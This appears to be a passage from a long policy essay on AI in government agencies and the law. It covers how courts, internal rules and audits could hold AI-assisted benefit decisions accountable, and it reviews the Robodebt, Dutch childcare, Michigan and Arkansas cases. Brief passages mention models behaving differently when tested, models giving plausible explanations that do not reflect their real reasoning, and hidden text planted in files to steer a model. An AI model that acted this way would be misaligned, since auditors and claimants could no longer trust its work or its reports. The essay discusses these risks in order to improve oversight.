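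The list suits a model that predicts one thing, such as whether a tax return is false, but it works less well for the invented benefits office. The claimant would receive her data, find both doctors' letters there and have nothing to correct. She would learn from the error rate that summaries sometimes omit evidence, but not that hers did. The office's language model also has no objective function that corresponds to disability. Its makers trained it to produce text, and the office gave it instructions in ordinary words, so it lacks the mathematically exact goal that Coglianese and Lai think could make agencies more accountable.

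A court could still catch the mistake in her case by applying the ordinary legal test. Nobody at the office considered the specialist's letter, so the agency failed to consider a relevant factor. A judge could see this without understanding a neural network, as long as the summary was in the record.

Coglianese, in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, applies the argument to chatbots and limits it. He compares them to a taxi driver who is as sure how to achieve world peace as how to fix potholes. When he asked ChatGPT about the US limit on ozone in the air, it recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60 and gave reasons. He argues that the Environmental Protection Agency could not lawfully rely on this answer alone. The agency sets only one national limit, so nobody can measure how often the tool gets such questions right, and officials would still have to compare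 the options and forecast their effects. An agency can measure a tool's performance on a repeatable task, and if the tool proves better than people, Coglianese thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be unlawful.

Summarising a benefits file is a repeatable task, so the office could test the summaries by having experienced staff read whole files and look for omissions. The recommendations would be harder to test. If a claimant's chances can differ by 46 points from one judge to another, a system that agrees with past decisions may only have learned the habits of the people who made them.

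Critics reply that an official can at least answer questions. At the panel where Coglianese spoke, Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade-union body, said that a court may be unable to tell what steps an advanced system took to reach its result, Government Executive reports. The difference matters more outside court, because judges seldom question officials about their thinking, whereas a supervisor or a legislative committee can ask the caseworker what he made of the second letter. He would have to admit that he never saw it, which would be useful to know. A model asked why it left the letter out might give a plausible answer that doesn't reflect the real cause. A refusal letter drafted by a model could likewise contain reasons that nobody ever had. The title of Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025) raises this prospect.

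A more basic difficulty is that Coglianese and his co-authors mainly show that the law permits agencies to use AI, not that it would control agencies that do. AI passes these tests easily partly because courts demand little of any agency. Coglianese and Lehr cite a count of 64 Supreme Court cases since 1982 on whether an agency had acted arbitrarily, and the agency won more than 90 percent. Courts defer most on technical questions, which would include the design of a model. Agencies also don't normally have to explain why they inspect one person and not another, so a model that only chooses whom to investigate could escape this review altogether. Coglianese and Lai expect people who allege racial discrimination by an algorithm to face an "uphill climb", partly because nobody can say how much weight the model gave to race. Critics could cite all of this as evidence that institutions can escape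 control.

Existing law reaches some crude cases. A 2026 court ruling dealt with humanities grants that officials had screened with ChatGPT, and Ascher's *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI* recommends the ruling as a guide to what not to do.

### Control from inside the agency

In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) is more sceptical about courts and statutes, which he thinks influence agencies only marginally. He puts more hope in internal administrative law, that is, the guidelines, procedures and quality checks through which a bureaucracy governs its own staff. He notes that repeated reforms and lawsuits failed to fix Social Security's disability programme, and that what improvement there was came largely from within the agency.

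Haim argues that an algorithm can itself be an instrument of internal control, because managers can use it to guide caseworkers' discretion or check their work. Designing one therefore involves policy choices. His example is a child-protection hotline that uses a model to estimate the risk in each call. A child may come to harm if the model rates a dangerous case as safe, while rating safe cases as dangerous puts families, often poor ones, through needless investigations. The agency must decide how many errors of each kind it will tolerate. It must also expect odd failures, such as a low score for a family that has no local record only because it has just moved from another state. A court hearing one family's complaint is badly placed to judge these matters.

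Haim finds the beginnings of an internal law of algorithms in frameworks and guidance from federal bodies. These documents call for repeated evaluation of the whole system, including the people who use it. They also start to specify how officials should work with a model's output, which goes further than requiring a human in the loop. At the benefits office, such a rule might require caseworkers to open every medical letter before they sign, and a second reader to check a random sample of summaries against the files.

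An obvious weakness of internal rules as a means of democratic control is that the agency writes and enforces them. Haim acknowledges that staff resistance, conflicting goals and political pressure can defeat them, so he wants outside law to set standards for method and disclosure. Internal rules may also be hard for outsiders to see. An agency normally has to put a binding rule out for public comment, but it can issue or change guidance without consulting the public or publishing documentation. If caseworkers nearly always follow a model that is officially advisory, courts may have to decide whether it has become a binding rule in practice.

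Crews, in *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI*, also prefers standards that grow inside agencies, but chiefly because he doubts that judge-made ones would last. He writes about how agencies make general rules, not how they decide individual claims. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the main American statute on agency rulemaking, is unclear about AI, and much of what courts now require comes from their own past decisions. Since a 1973 ruling, agencies have had to disclose important data behind a proposed rule. A litigant might ask a court to extend this duty to the prompts that officials gave a model. Crews warns that the attempt could backfire by giving the Supreme Court a chance to abolish the 1973 doctrine. The current Court keeps close to the text of statutes, and one of its members, Brett Kavanaugh, has already written that the doctrine is inconsistent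 with the text of the Act.

He would give agencies time to settle on common practices, which courts could then enforce as custom. His example is the minimum period for public comment on a proposed rule. The Act doesn't specify a number of days, but an official advisory body recommended at least 30, which became the norm, and courts began to use it as a benchmark.

Few outsiders can see whether an agency keeps its prompts, though, whereas the length of a comment period is public. If most agencies routinely discarded their prompts, courts that followed Crews's method would have no custom to enforce. His warning is also a problem for the view that existing law is enough, since it implies that courts might soon require less disclosure than they do now.

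### When every file passes through one model

The comparison between human and machine error rates leaves out how errors combine. Suppose a caseworker and a reviewer each miss an important fact in one file out of ten. If they read the files separately and their lapses are unrelated, both will miss it in one file out of a hundred. If both rely on a summary that omits the fact in one file out of ten, the reviewer catches none of the omissions and the rate stays at one in ten.

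A shared error also repeatedly affects the same kind of person. In Arkansas, an algorithm reduced an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", according to the Center for Progressive Reform, an American think tank. A careless assessor might do that once, but a program will do it to every similar patient until somebody changes it. Haim reports that accusations of unemployment fraud rose fivefold in Michigan after the state automated its search for fraud, and that litigation later led to the reversal of 70 percent of the fraud claims.

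Human errors aren't independent either. TRAC followed 130 immigration judges who decided asylum cases from fiscal year 2021 to fiscal year 2026. Three quarters of them denied a larger share of claims at the end than at the beginning, by an average of 33 percentage points. Whatever the right share was, so many judges moving in the same direction suggests a common cause, such as government policy or a change in the cases before them.

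Appeals are a poor way to find an error that runs through many cases. Each claimant sees one refusal, and the appeal body may correct it but leave the system unchanged. One of Haim's main objections to judicial review is that it is sporadic and concentrates on individual mistakes. When people make the decisions, outsiders can at least compare one decision-maker with another. TRAC's figures raise suspicions about San Francisco because one judge there granted nearly every claim while another granted almost none. If a single model prepared every file, the decisions might be uniform, and outsiders would lose this warning sign.

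In *Rational Opacity*, a United Nations University article, Tshilidzi Marwala accepts that human institutions have always been opaque. He objects that a persistent person can question a flawed human judgement and get it overturned, but challenging decisions one at a time achieves little against a system that makes millions a day.

Coglianese and Lai see an advantage in the same uniformity. An agency that finds a fault in a common algorithm can modify one system, which may be easier than retraining many people. Retraining can be slow. According to GAO, the variation between the disability judges fell by only 5 percentage points between 2007 and 2015, and FEDweek, a publication for federal employees, reports that even this took extra training and stronger quality checks. An agency can also test a model in ways that it can't test a person. The benefits office could run a thousand old files through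 its system, with and without a specialist's letter, and count how often the letter changed the summary. The same test would work less well on a caseworker, who would get bored and start to recognise the files.

This is a good reply to the claim that shared errors must be worse, but it assumes that the agency looks for faults and wants to correct them. Coglianese and Lai recommend that agencies run a new system alongside human decision-makers for a while, publish the test results and keep testing before they irreversibly lose experienced staff. This is advice to administrators, and an agency that fears embarrassment or a large bill for back payments could ignore it until somebody sued. For that reason, some scholars who share Coglianese and Lai's optimism about the technology want to turn such advice into legal duties.

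## The case that AI can make government easier to oversee

Caputo proposes several such duties. He also claims, more boldly than Coglianese and Lai, that AI could make agencies easier to control than they are now, because the judges, legislators and citizens who oversee them can use it too.

### The capability-accountability trap

Caputo traces the problem to the American railroads. In the 1880s, the rates a railroad charged inside one state could devastate farmers in the next, and neither judges nor state legislators could work out what a reasonable rate would be. In 1887 Congress created a commission of specialists. This increased what Caputo calls government's "capability", meaning its ability to process information, coordinate action and carry out solutions on the scale its problems demand. But people who couldn't work out a reasonable rate themselves also couldn't tell whether the commission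 had found one. In what Caputo calls the capability-accountability trap, complex problems need expert agencies, but generalist overseers can't follow what the experts do. Making the agencies simple enough to follow would leave them unable to do the work.

American law gave overseers things to check that they could understand. It settled which body held which power, and it required agencies to give reasons based on a record and to disclose information. A judge can check whether an agency answered the main objections without knowing whether its conclusion is right. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) treats this as an achievement, since it let legislatures and courts keep some control over bodies that knew more than they did. The approach had limits, though. Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly said, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency," while the Supreme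 Court was deliberating on an air pollution case in 1984.

The procedures also accumulated, because each generation added some and removed few. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air. It had to process 700,000 comments, and the new rule came with a 200-page preamble. Outsiders now have to understand the procedure as well as the science, which favours companies and campaign groups that can afford specialists.

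Caputo uses the trap to explain recent Supreme Court decisions that others attribute to partisanship or hostility to agencies. In 2024 the Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. In June 2026 it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Both decisions moved authority to someone the public can identify. He thinks the Court is right that government has become too hard to follow, but a question about air chemistry is just as technical when a judge answers it. He grants that politics shaped every episode in this history, so the history is better as an illustration of the trap than as proof that technology caused it.

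### Why the cost of understanding might fall

Punch cards and computers helped agencies handle more cases and produce more records, but scarce human experts still had to read the results. Caputo hopes general-purpose AI can do some of that reading. It can put technical material into plain language, identify the assumptions behind a conclusion, and answer questions about records that committee staff don't have time to read.

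Until now, he says, the cost of overseeing government has risen at least as fast as the complexity of what it does. Government can escape the trap only if that cost starts to rise more slowly than complexity. He gives three reasons why it might: checking an answer usually takes less work than producing one, auditors can reuse a well-designed test on many systems and cases, and they can compare what their tests predicted with what happened.

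AI could plausibly make the benefits office easier to oversee. Suppose its AI summaries omit medical evidence in about 5 percent of files. Experienced staff could estimate that rate to within roughly 1.4 percentage points by checking a random thousand files, and they would need about the same number whether the office decided fifty thousand claims a year or a million. But the work grows with the number of questions they need to answer. If one claimant in a hundred has a particular rare illness, the sample will contain about ten of them, too few to show whether the system treats them worse. Staff would also need to repeat the check for each new model.

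Caputo says his claim could be false. If the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems, his main proposal would only add more paperwork.

He expects AI to help most with benefit claims and similar decisions, where the main difficulty is the number of cases. For a technical rule such as an air-quality limit, AI can't remove scientific uncertainty, though it could make the experts' judgement easier to audit. AI is most dangerous when the choice is about values, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, because an agency could present a political choice as a technical result. He calls this "values laundering", and he wants AI to explain such choices and let people make them.

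### Tools for committees, claimants and commenters

Caputo imagines a system for legislators that holds every major rule together with its record. Committee staff could ask it what drives a cost estimate, which alternatives the agency considered and which words in the statute the agency relies on.

Such a tool could expose value judgements that are easy to miss. Suppose a rule costs $30 million now and prevents $100 million of damage in thirty years. Discounted at 3 percent a year, the benefit is worth about $41 million today, so the rule looks worthwhile. At 7 percent it is worth about $13 million, and the rule looks wasteful. A legislator can have a view on how much the future should count without any training in economics, but somebody has to tell her that the result depends on it.

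The system could also warn members of Congress when an agency starts to interpret a statute in a new way. Congress now often relies on organised groups for such warnings, and the groups best placed to give them are those with the money to watch agencies constantly.

Claimants would get individual reasons instead of a form letter. In Caputo's example, a claimant who is refused learns that the medical evidence didn't rule out sedentary work, which jobs an expert thinks they could do, and what evidence an appeal would need. The same interface would explain deadlines and procedure, but would have to avoid giving legal advice.

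This could help the woman in the invented refusal. The system drafts her letter from the summary, which lacks the specialist's report, so a specific letter might tell her to send in recent evidence from a specialist. Because she has already done that, she would know at once that something had gone wrong, which she couldn't tell from a vaguer letter.

For public comments on proposed rules, Caputo describes three layers:

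- An AI-written explanation of the proposal, and a chatbot that answers questions about it, would both cite the underlying documents.
- An interview would help people describe how the rule affects them, what they dispute and what they would prefer. Anyone could still send ordinary text.
- The agency would group the comments by issue, answer each group and publish the weight it gives to different kinds of comment. Form letters, for instance, could count as a sign of how many people care, but not as separate pieces of technical evidence.

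Disclosing the weights would make oversight easier, since agencies already sort comments by rules of thumb that outsiders can't see. But with grouping, one person's unusual objection may end up in a large group and get an answer to somebody else's point. Outsiders could check for this only if the agency published the comments in each group as well as the weights.

### The Model and System Dossier

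Caputo's first legal proposal would extend the administrative record to AI. He would require a "Model and System Dossier" whenever an agency adopts a new AI system that it will rely on to make rules or decide cases. The table lists the dossier's nine elements and what each might contain at the benefits office.

| Element | What the agency documents | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, scope and role | What the system does, whether it advises or decides, and whether reviewers really use their discretion | It summarises and recommends; how often caseworkers depart from the recommendation |
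| Data provenance | Where the training data came from, what the system processes, known gaps | Whether handwritten and scanned letters reach the model |
| Performance | Error rates on suitable measures, with separate results for different groups | How often summaries omit medical evidence, and for which conditions |
| Stress tests | How testers made it fail, what the agency fixed, why it went ahead despite the rest | Conflicting letters, very long files, hidden text meant to steer the model |
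| Monitoring | How the agency will notice a decline, and what triggers a review | A monthly check of sampled files |
| Explanatory outputs | What anyone can reconstruct about a single decision, and how reliable that is | The summary, its references to the file, the drafted reasons |
| Change log | Every retraining or change in data or processing, with the reason | Each new model and each new version of the prompt |
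| Governance | Who owns the system, may change it and reviews it | A named manager for the summaries |
| Vendor limits | Audit rights, access to data, ease of switching, what trade secrecy keeps out | Whether outside auditors may test the model |

The paperwork would depend on the stakes, so a system that sorts incoming mail would need very little. Much of this resembles guidance that federal agencies already have, but the dossier would be part of the administrative record, so a litigant could ask a court to find it inadequate.

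The dossier would be more useful to a legislative committee than to the claimant. The committee could use it to answer several of its questions, including how often summaries leave out evidence and how often caseworkers disagree with the system. But like the error rates that Coglianese and Lehr would disclose, the dossier describes the system and not the claimant's case. To fill that gap, the office would also have to keep each summary in the claimant's file.

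### When the office replaces its model

AI systems change much more often than regulations do. Agencies would struggle to keep their systems up to date if every update required public consultation, but without any such requirement, they could change policy by changing their software. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", under which an update creates new duties if it significantly changes what the system does.

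Suppose the vendor replaces the office's model. Officials run the same thousand old files through the old and new models and apply his four tests.

The system recommends refusal in 41 percent of files, up from 40 percent. Caputo wants a threshold fixed in advance, and a one-point change would probably fall below it.

A tenth of the files come from people whose conditions vary from week to week. Their refusal rate rises from 45 to 60 percent, while everyone else does slightly better, so the rise barely shows in the overall figure. The change would count as material even though the new model might be more accurate on average.

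The reasoning test checks whether the results now depend on different factors. If the old model relied mainly on work history and the new one relies on medical evidence, claimants need to know so they can prepare their cases differently. Caputo suggests comparing activity inside the network on a fixed set of cases before and after retraining. This wouldn't work well here, since the parts of two different networks don't correspond neatly, and an office that rents a model usually can't see inside it. Running the old files with and without particular documents would be more practical.

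The architecture test asks whether the basic structure of the model has changed, which justifies closer scrutiny than retraining the old one would.

The office would then have to update its dossier, announce the change and explain the effects it expects, with more process for bigger changes. Caputo describes this as lighter than a full round of public comment. But he argues elsewhere that a model change which alters the standard in practice has amended the rule and should go through the usual amendment procedure. For many rules that procedure includes public comment, so an agency could not always be sure which procedure it had to follow.

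The benefits office could also avoid the trigger by arguing that the legal test for disability has not changed and that its model only advises. Agencies already use a similar argument to keep systems out of the high-impact category. The best evidence against this argument would be the dossier's figures on how often caseworkers depart from the model's recommendation. If they almost never do, changing the model changes who gets benefits.

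### Deference to audit

Under the last of the three proposals, "deference to audit", judges would ask whether the agency produced the dossier, tested the system properly, kept monitoring it and had somebody independent verify the results. If it did, the court would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. An agency that had skipped these steps would face more sceptical review. Caputo doesn't want judges to evaluate algorithms, and he thinks that making the agency explain each AI-assisted decision in ordinary terms would invite plausible stories invented afterwards.

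A challenger could defeat the presumption by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the agency's tests had missed, but not by expressing general distrust of AI. If the challenge succeeded, the court would usually send the matter back without cancelling every decision the system had touched, since that could leave millions of people waiting. Cancellation might still be necessary if the system had systematically refused eligible people. If a vendor claimed trade secrecy, the court could let the challenger's experts see the material in confidence.

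What counts as a technical part matters a good deal. The claimant's best argument is still that nobody considered her specialist's letter. The office's lawyers might reply that the audit had approved the summaries, with their known error rate, and that the court should defer to the audit. If a judge accepted this, the claimant would be worse off than under existing law. The proposal would be safer if the presumption covered only the choice and testing of the system, and never whether somebody had considered the evidence in a particular case.

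The idea is also somewhat circular. Courts began to check procedure because they couldn't judge substance, and here they would check the procedure for auditing. Caputo concedes that this is an odd conclusion for an article about excessive procedure. He hopes, more speculatively, that research on AI itself will eventually help. If researchers could verify what goals a system pursues, read its reasoning from its internal activity, and use some AI systems to monitor others, auditors could examine the substance directly and some procedures could be dropped. He accepts that none of this research may mature. Even if it does, someone would still have to show that the office's general-purpose model pursues the aims of the benefits statute.

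*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* warns that the most advanced models may behave differently when tested, which would be a more immediate weakness of audits. Checking a random sample of real files afterwards largely avoids this problem, because the model has already done the work. This is a strong reason to give the monitoring plan more weight than an agency's pre-launch tests.

Auditors may be the scarcest part of the scheme. Caputo wants audit units inside agencies, outside checks by GAO and the inspectors general, and a central office to review the systems with the greatest impact. He admits that internal units may lack independence and that the outside bodies need more technical staff. But GAO told Congress in its fiscal 2027 budget testimony that its funding had been flat since 2024 and that it would have to cut staff even with the 5.9 percent increase it was requesting.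 The central office would probably belong to the White House budget office, which also has orders to speed up the use of AI.

All three proposals would be strongest as statutes. But Congress would have to pass them, and Caputo himself describes Congress as structurally incapable of overseeing existing agencies. If courts tried to create the duties themselves, they would face the problem Crews identified, that the current Supreme Court may reject requirements it can't find in the text of the Act.

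### What overseers have done with AI so far

The least encouraging trial was at the Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with nonpartisan research. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI, but less than 3% of results met their standards* (2026) reports that the service spent two years testing six models on summaries of about 1,000 bills, hoping to clear a backlog. Its director told a House committee in June 2026 that less than 3 percent of the results met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. She asked for $1.6 million a year for better models and five specialists.

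A bill is much shorter than the record of a major rule, so this is a poor result for anyone who expects committees to use chatbots to query such records. But models improved a great deal over those two years, and the figure may be a poor guide to the newest ones. The service also publishes its summaries under its own name, whereas an aide looking for questions to ask could probably use rougher ones. Legislators are already using AI without waiting for better results. The day before the hearing, a member of the House said that "most staff" use AI, after her office submitted an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded".

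Other parliaments have also adopted AI quickly and informally. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Implementing AI in parliaments* (2026), which summarises the organisation's meeting with officials from 23 parliaments, gives a preliminary figure of 88 percent of parliaments using AI. Much of this use is undeclared, and some members buy tools with their allowances. The officials worried that junior staff would no longer learn the institution's business by doing its routine work, the same loss of expertise that critics fear inside agencies.

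Parliament of South Africa's *AI Driven Research Tools* (2026), training material for legislators, shows what everyday use might look like. It includes a model prompt that a committee member can use to request a one-page summary of a department's annual performance report. The page would cover key issues and areas that may need oversight, separate facts from interpretation, and note what needs further checking. This is sensible advice, and it may well help a busy member ask better questions. But the AI works from the department's own account. If the benefits office never mentioned the omissions in its report, the summary wouldn't either, and a member who read nothing else would be in the caseworker's position.

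*A Greek Government Decisions Dataset for Public-Sector Analysis and Insight* (2025) proposes an automated auditor for Diavgeia, the website where Greek public bodies publish their decisions. It would compare each new decision with the same body's earlier ones and flag contradictions or unusual behaviour as soon as the decision appeared. This is still only a proposal, and it would work only where governments publish their decisions.

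Audit offices have been more cautious than parliaments. *The state of artificial intelligence in public audit*, an OECD working paper from May 2026 based on consultations with 15 audit institutions, finds that their use of AI is at an early stage, with a gap between pilots and routine operation. Staff at some of them already have the tools. The European Court of Auditors' *AI Strategy 2026-2030* says that more than half its employees had received generative AI and that the rest would get it by early 2026.

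GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Use Cases* describes a working tool that searches legislation for instructions for GAO to carry out audits, summarises the context and points out possible duplicates. GAO's chief data officer believes AI is helping the office keep up with requests from Congress, according to Federal News Network's *GAO leans into AI as research tool*. Measurements are not yet available. GAO's *AI Strategy* (2026) promises measures of results before the 2027 update, and rates the office's progress in every area as "foundational" or "developing", the lower two of three levels. It also requires staff to review AI-generated material, ground it in sources that others can verify, and disclose its use. These are good rules for an auditor, but following them takes up some of the time that AI saves.

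There is plenty of evidence that overseers use AI, but very little about whether they now catch more mistakes. An audit office could test whether AI helps by planting known errors in a set of agency files, giving half its teams an AI tool, and counting the errors each half finds.

### Slanted explanations and shared vendors

Another problem with Caputo's tools for explaining rules is that the agency running them could slant the answers without lying. A chatbot could dwell on a rule's benefits, mention its costs briefly and describe the alternatives without enthusiasm, and people might trust it more than a press release because it seems neutral. Caputo would require agencies to present credible alternatives with the strongest arguments for them, have an outside body sample the chatbot's answers, and let people sue over serious bias.

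Sampling a chatbot's answers may not be enough, because it gives each person a different answer and might mislead only people who ask a certain kind of question. Opponents can quote a slanted preamble and reply to it because everyone reads the same text. With a chatbot, the agency would have to store the conversations and let outsiders search them, which raises a privacy problem when claimants have described their illnesses. Caputo would also make the chatbot's answers legally non-binding. This protects the written rule, but someone who misses a deadline because of a wrong answer might have no remedy.

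His partial remedy for invented reasons is to check every citation against the record. This would catch a letter that relied on a nonexistent document, but not the missing specialist's report, because every citation in the claimant's refusal could be correct.

A safer arrangement would let outsiders run their own AI on the raw record, but it may be the same AI the agency uses. FedScoop reports that both chambers of Congress use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and large federal agencies have also given their staff the major chatbots. In Australia, Microsoft Copilot is the recommended tool for summarising documents on the parliamentary network, according to the Parliament's *AI transparency statement*. If an agency's model tends to overlook a certain kind of evidence, a committee that checks the agency's work with the same model may overlook it too.

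Vendors can also withdraw their products. One parliament told the IPU meeting that its provider had switched off a model two weeks earlier, so staff had to find and test a replacement in a hurry. GAO has reduced this risk by building its own system, Galileo. An official told MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, that commercial products didn't suit GAO's audit standards. Few legislatures could afford to do the same. A cheaper precaution is to run important checks on models from two companies and have a person look at the files where the models disagree.

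None of this helps if legislators don't want to oversee an agency. Caputo accepts that they may find that oversight hurts them politically, or may prefer to leave an agency alone and blame it later. AI makes oversight easier without giving legislators a new reason to do it.

Governments have good reasons to follow what their overseers say. DSIT, the British department for science and technology, describes a tool called Parlex that searches and summarises parliamentary records for officials and gives them information about individual members. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reports that four federal departments compared AI summaries of committee meetings with human ones. Being better informed may help officials answer questions well, or it may just help them avoid awkward ones.

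The British government has also built an AI tool that searches the statute book for duties to report and consult. The parliamentary question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) described the tool's purpose as finding disproportionate duties. The Attorney General replied that it only locates the duties and doesn't indicate whether they are useful. Ministers will have to judge that, and some of the reports they might want to drop are owed to Parliament.

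## How long earlier automated systems went uncorrected

Governments automated decisions about benefits long before they had language models, and some of those systems took money or care away from large numbers of people who had done nothing wrong. Court judgments and inquiry reports on four such cases, from Australia, the Netherlands, Michigan and Arkansas, show who objected, who stopped the system and how long that took. All four places had elections, independent courts and a free press throughout, so the cases are a reasonable test of whether an institution can go uncorrected in practice despite these checks.

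### Robodebt

Under Australian law, a person's benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in that fortnight. Tax records usually show only a total for a longer period. From July 2015 the Department of Human Services ran a system, later known as Robodebt, that divided this total evenly among the fortnights in that period and compared the result with the earnings people had reported.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income for the second half. The system averages her A$13,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, so it counts A$500 as unreported income in each fortnight she was on benefits.

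It then sent her a letter. If she couldn't explain the discrepancy with payslips or bank statements, which might be several years old, the system raised a debt. The government could then take the money from her tax refund or bank account. No official had to establish that she had been overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

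The earliest legal warning came in late 2014 from lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy. They advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 said the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March didn't mention averaging and claimed that officials would assess income as before. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes this history from the report of a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence.

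By the end of 2016, critics had publicly objected to the averaging, and some suggested it was unlawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme and concluded in April 2017 that it complied with the law. But the National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). It also found that a second official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and it cleared the other four people it investigated.

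People who appealed were winning, and by the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The government neither followed these decisions nor appealed them. The tribunal's lower tier sat in private and didn't publish its decisions on benefits, according to a paper on the Federal Court of Australia's website, but an appeal to the upper tier would have made the cases public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's finding that this shielded the department from bad publicity. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read an important 2017 ruling.

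Legal aid lawyers in Victoria took two Robodebt cases to the Federal Court. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department avoided a ruling in the first case by dropping the client's debt in 2019, although its own lawyers had told it that the scheme was probably unlawful. Victoria Legal Aid's *Centrelink waives another robo-debt as legal challenge continues* (2019) reports that the department also wiped the second client's debt of A$2,754. The second case continued, however, and in November 2019, four years and four months after Robodebt began, the government conceded that the debt was invalid.

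It took much longer to find out what officials had known. A class action settled on the first day of its trial without any admission of liability, and in 2021 Justice Murphy approved a payment of A$112 million. He saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The royal commission then uncovered thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the orders approving the earlier settlement and approved up to A$475 million in further compensation. He considered it certainly clear by 2017 that the scheme had no legal basis. The last payments should arrive by the end of July 2028.

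### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents part of the cost of childcare. According to NL Times (2020), from 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they filled in a document wrongly or paid too little of their own share. It also regarded dual nationality as suspicious. A risk model scored applications, and officials examined the ones it ranked highest. They then stopped the payments without giving reasons and demanded back everything the family had received.

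The model helped choose the families, but much of the damage came from the demand for full repayment, a rule that people applied. Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) describes a couple whose fines grew from €30,000 to €170,000 when they fell behind, and whose two daughters went into care.

Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that tens of thousands of parents were wrongly accused of fraud between 2004 and 2019. Counts of the children taken from affected families range from just over 1,600 to 3,104.

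The Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of parents in August 2017. Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the government, but the highest administrative court continued to accept the demand for full repayment until October 2019. In 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that ministers, civil servants, parliament and judges had all played a part (Dutch News, *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud*, 2020). A second inquiry into how this could have happened, published in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and law"), found that the courts had offered no protection and that the pursuit of supposed fraudsters had gone largely unnoticed for years (NL Times, *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"*, 2024).

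### Michigan's fraud detector

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It searched for discrepancies between what claimants and employers had reported, sent claimants questionnaires about them, and could find a claimant had committed fraud if they missed the deadline to respond. It also imposed the penalties. The state then seized wages and tax refunds.

Michigan Building Trades' *Supreme Court sustains legal option for falsely accused jobless claimants* counts 62,784 accusations. Michigan Public (2022) estimates that about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that when the agency re-examined some 28,000 of its fraud findings, it reversed 47.5 percent of those it had reviewed in the first months of 2017.

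The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015, 22 months after the system's launch, when a federal lawsuit was already under way. The agency committed to this change in a February 2017 settlement, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

The state returned the money it had taken but fought a class action for further damages, partly on the ground that the claimants had missed a six-month deadline for suing it. A lower court counted the six months from when the agency accused them of fraud, which meant people could lose the right to sue before they had lost any money. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court counted from the seizure of the money instead, and in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) it rejected the state's remaining arguments.

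The attorney general who took over the case about the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's automated system had called the agency's conduct "egregious" while running for office, but still appealed. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a court approved US$20 million for about 3,000 people in January 2024. That averages less than US$7,000 each, and the recipients were fewer than a tenth of the people wrongly accused.

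### Care hours in Arkansas

Arkansas's Medicaid program, which provides public health insurance for people with low incomes, pays carers to help disabled people with tasks such as washing and dressing. Nurses used to decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that grouped people by their diagnoses and answers to questions. A person's group largely determined their hours, and most people were limited to fewer than 40 a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018).

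The programme served more than 8,000 people. Seven who sued said they had lost an average of 43 percent of their hours, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Calo and Citron report that the algorithm left nearly half of recipients worse off, some of them alone for hours without food or access to a toilet. Under cross-examination, the agency and its partners admitted that they had missed errors that the claimants' side found, and that in many instances they lacked the expertise to find them.

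A judge protected the seven claimants with a temporary order in February 2017. In May 2018 he barred the state from using the algorithm for anyone because the state had not given the public adequate notice, but he allowed it to try again by adopting a proper rule. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Care-hours algorithm favored* (2018) reports that a legislative subcommittee backed an emergency rule to restore the algorithm three days later. The federal Medicaid office also told the state that it could not return to nurses' discretion, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. The state's Supreme Court later held, by five votes to two, that the emergency rule complied with the judge's order.

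This case doesn't fully support either side of the argument about democratic control. Elected legislators were told about the algorithm and approved it, which gave it more public authority than it had before the lawsuit. But the ruling was about how the state had adopted the algorithm, so it left open whether the algorithm gave people the care they needed.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Michigan | Arkansas |
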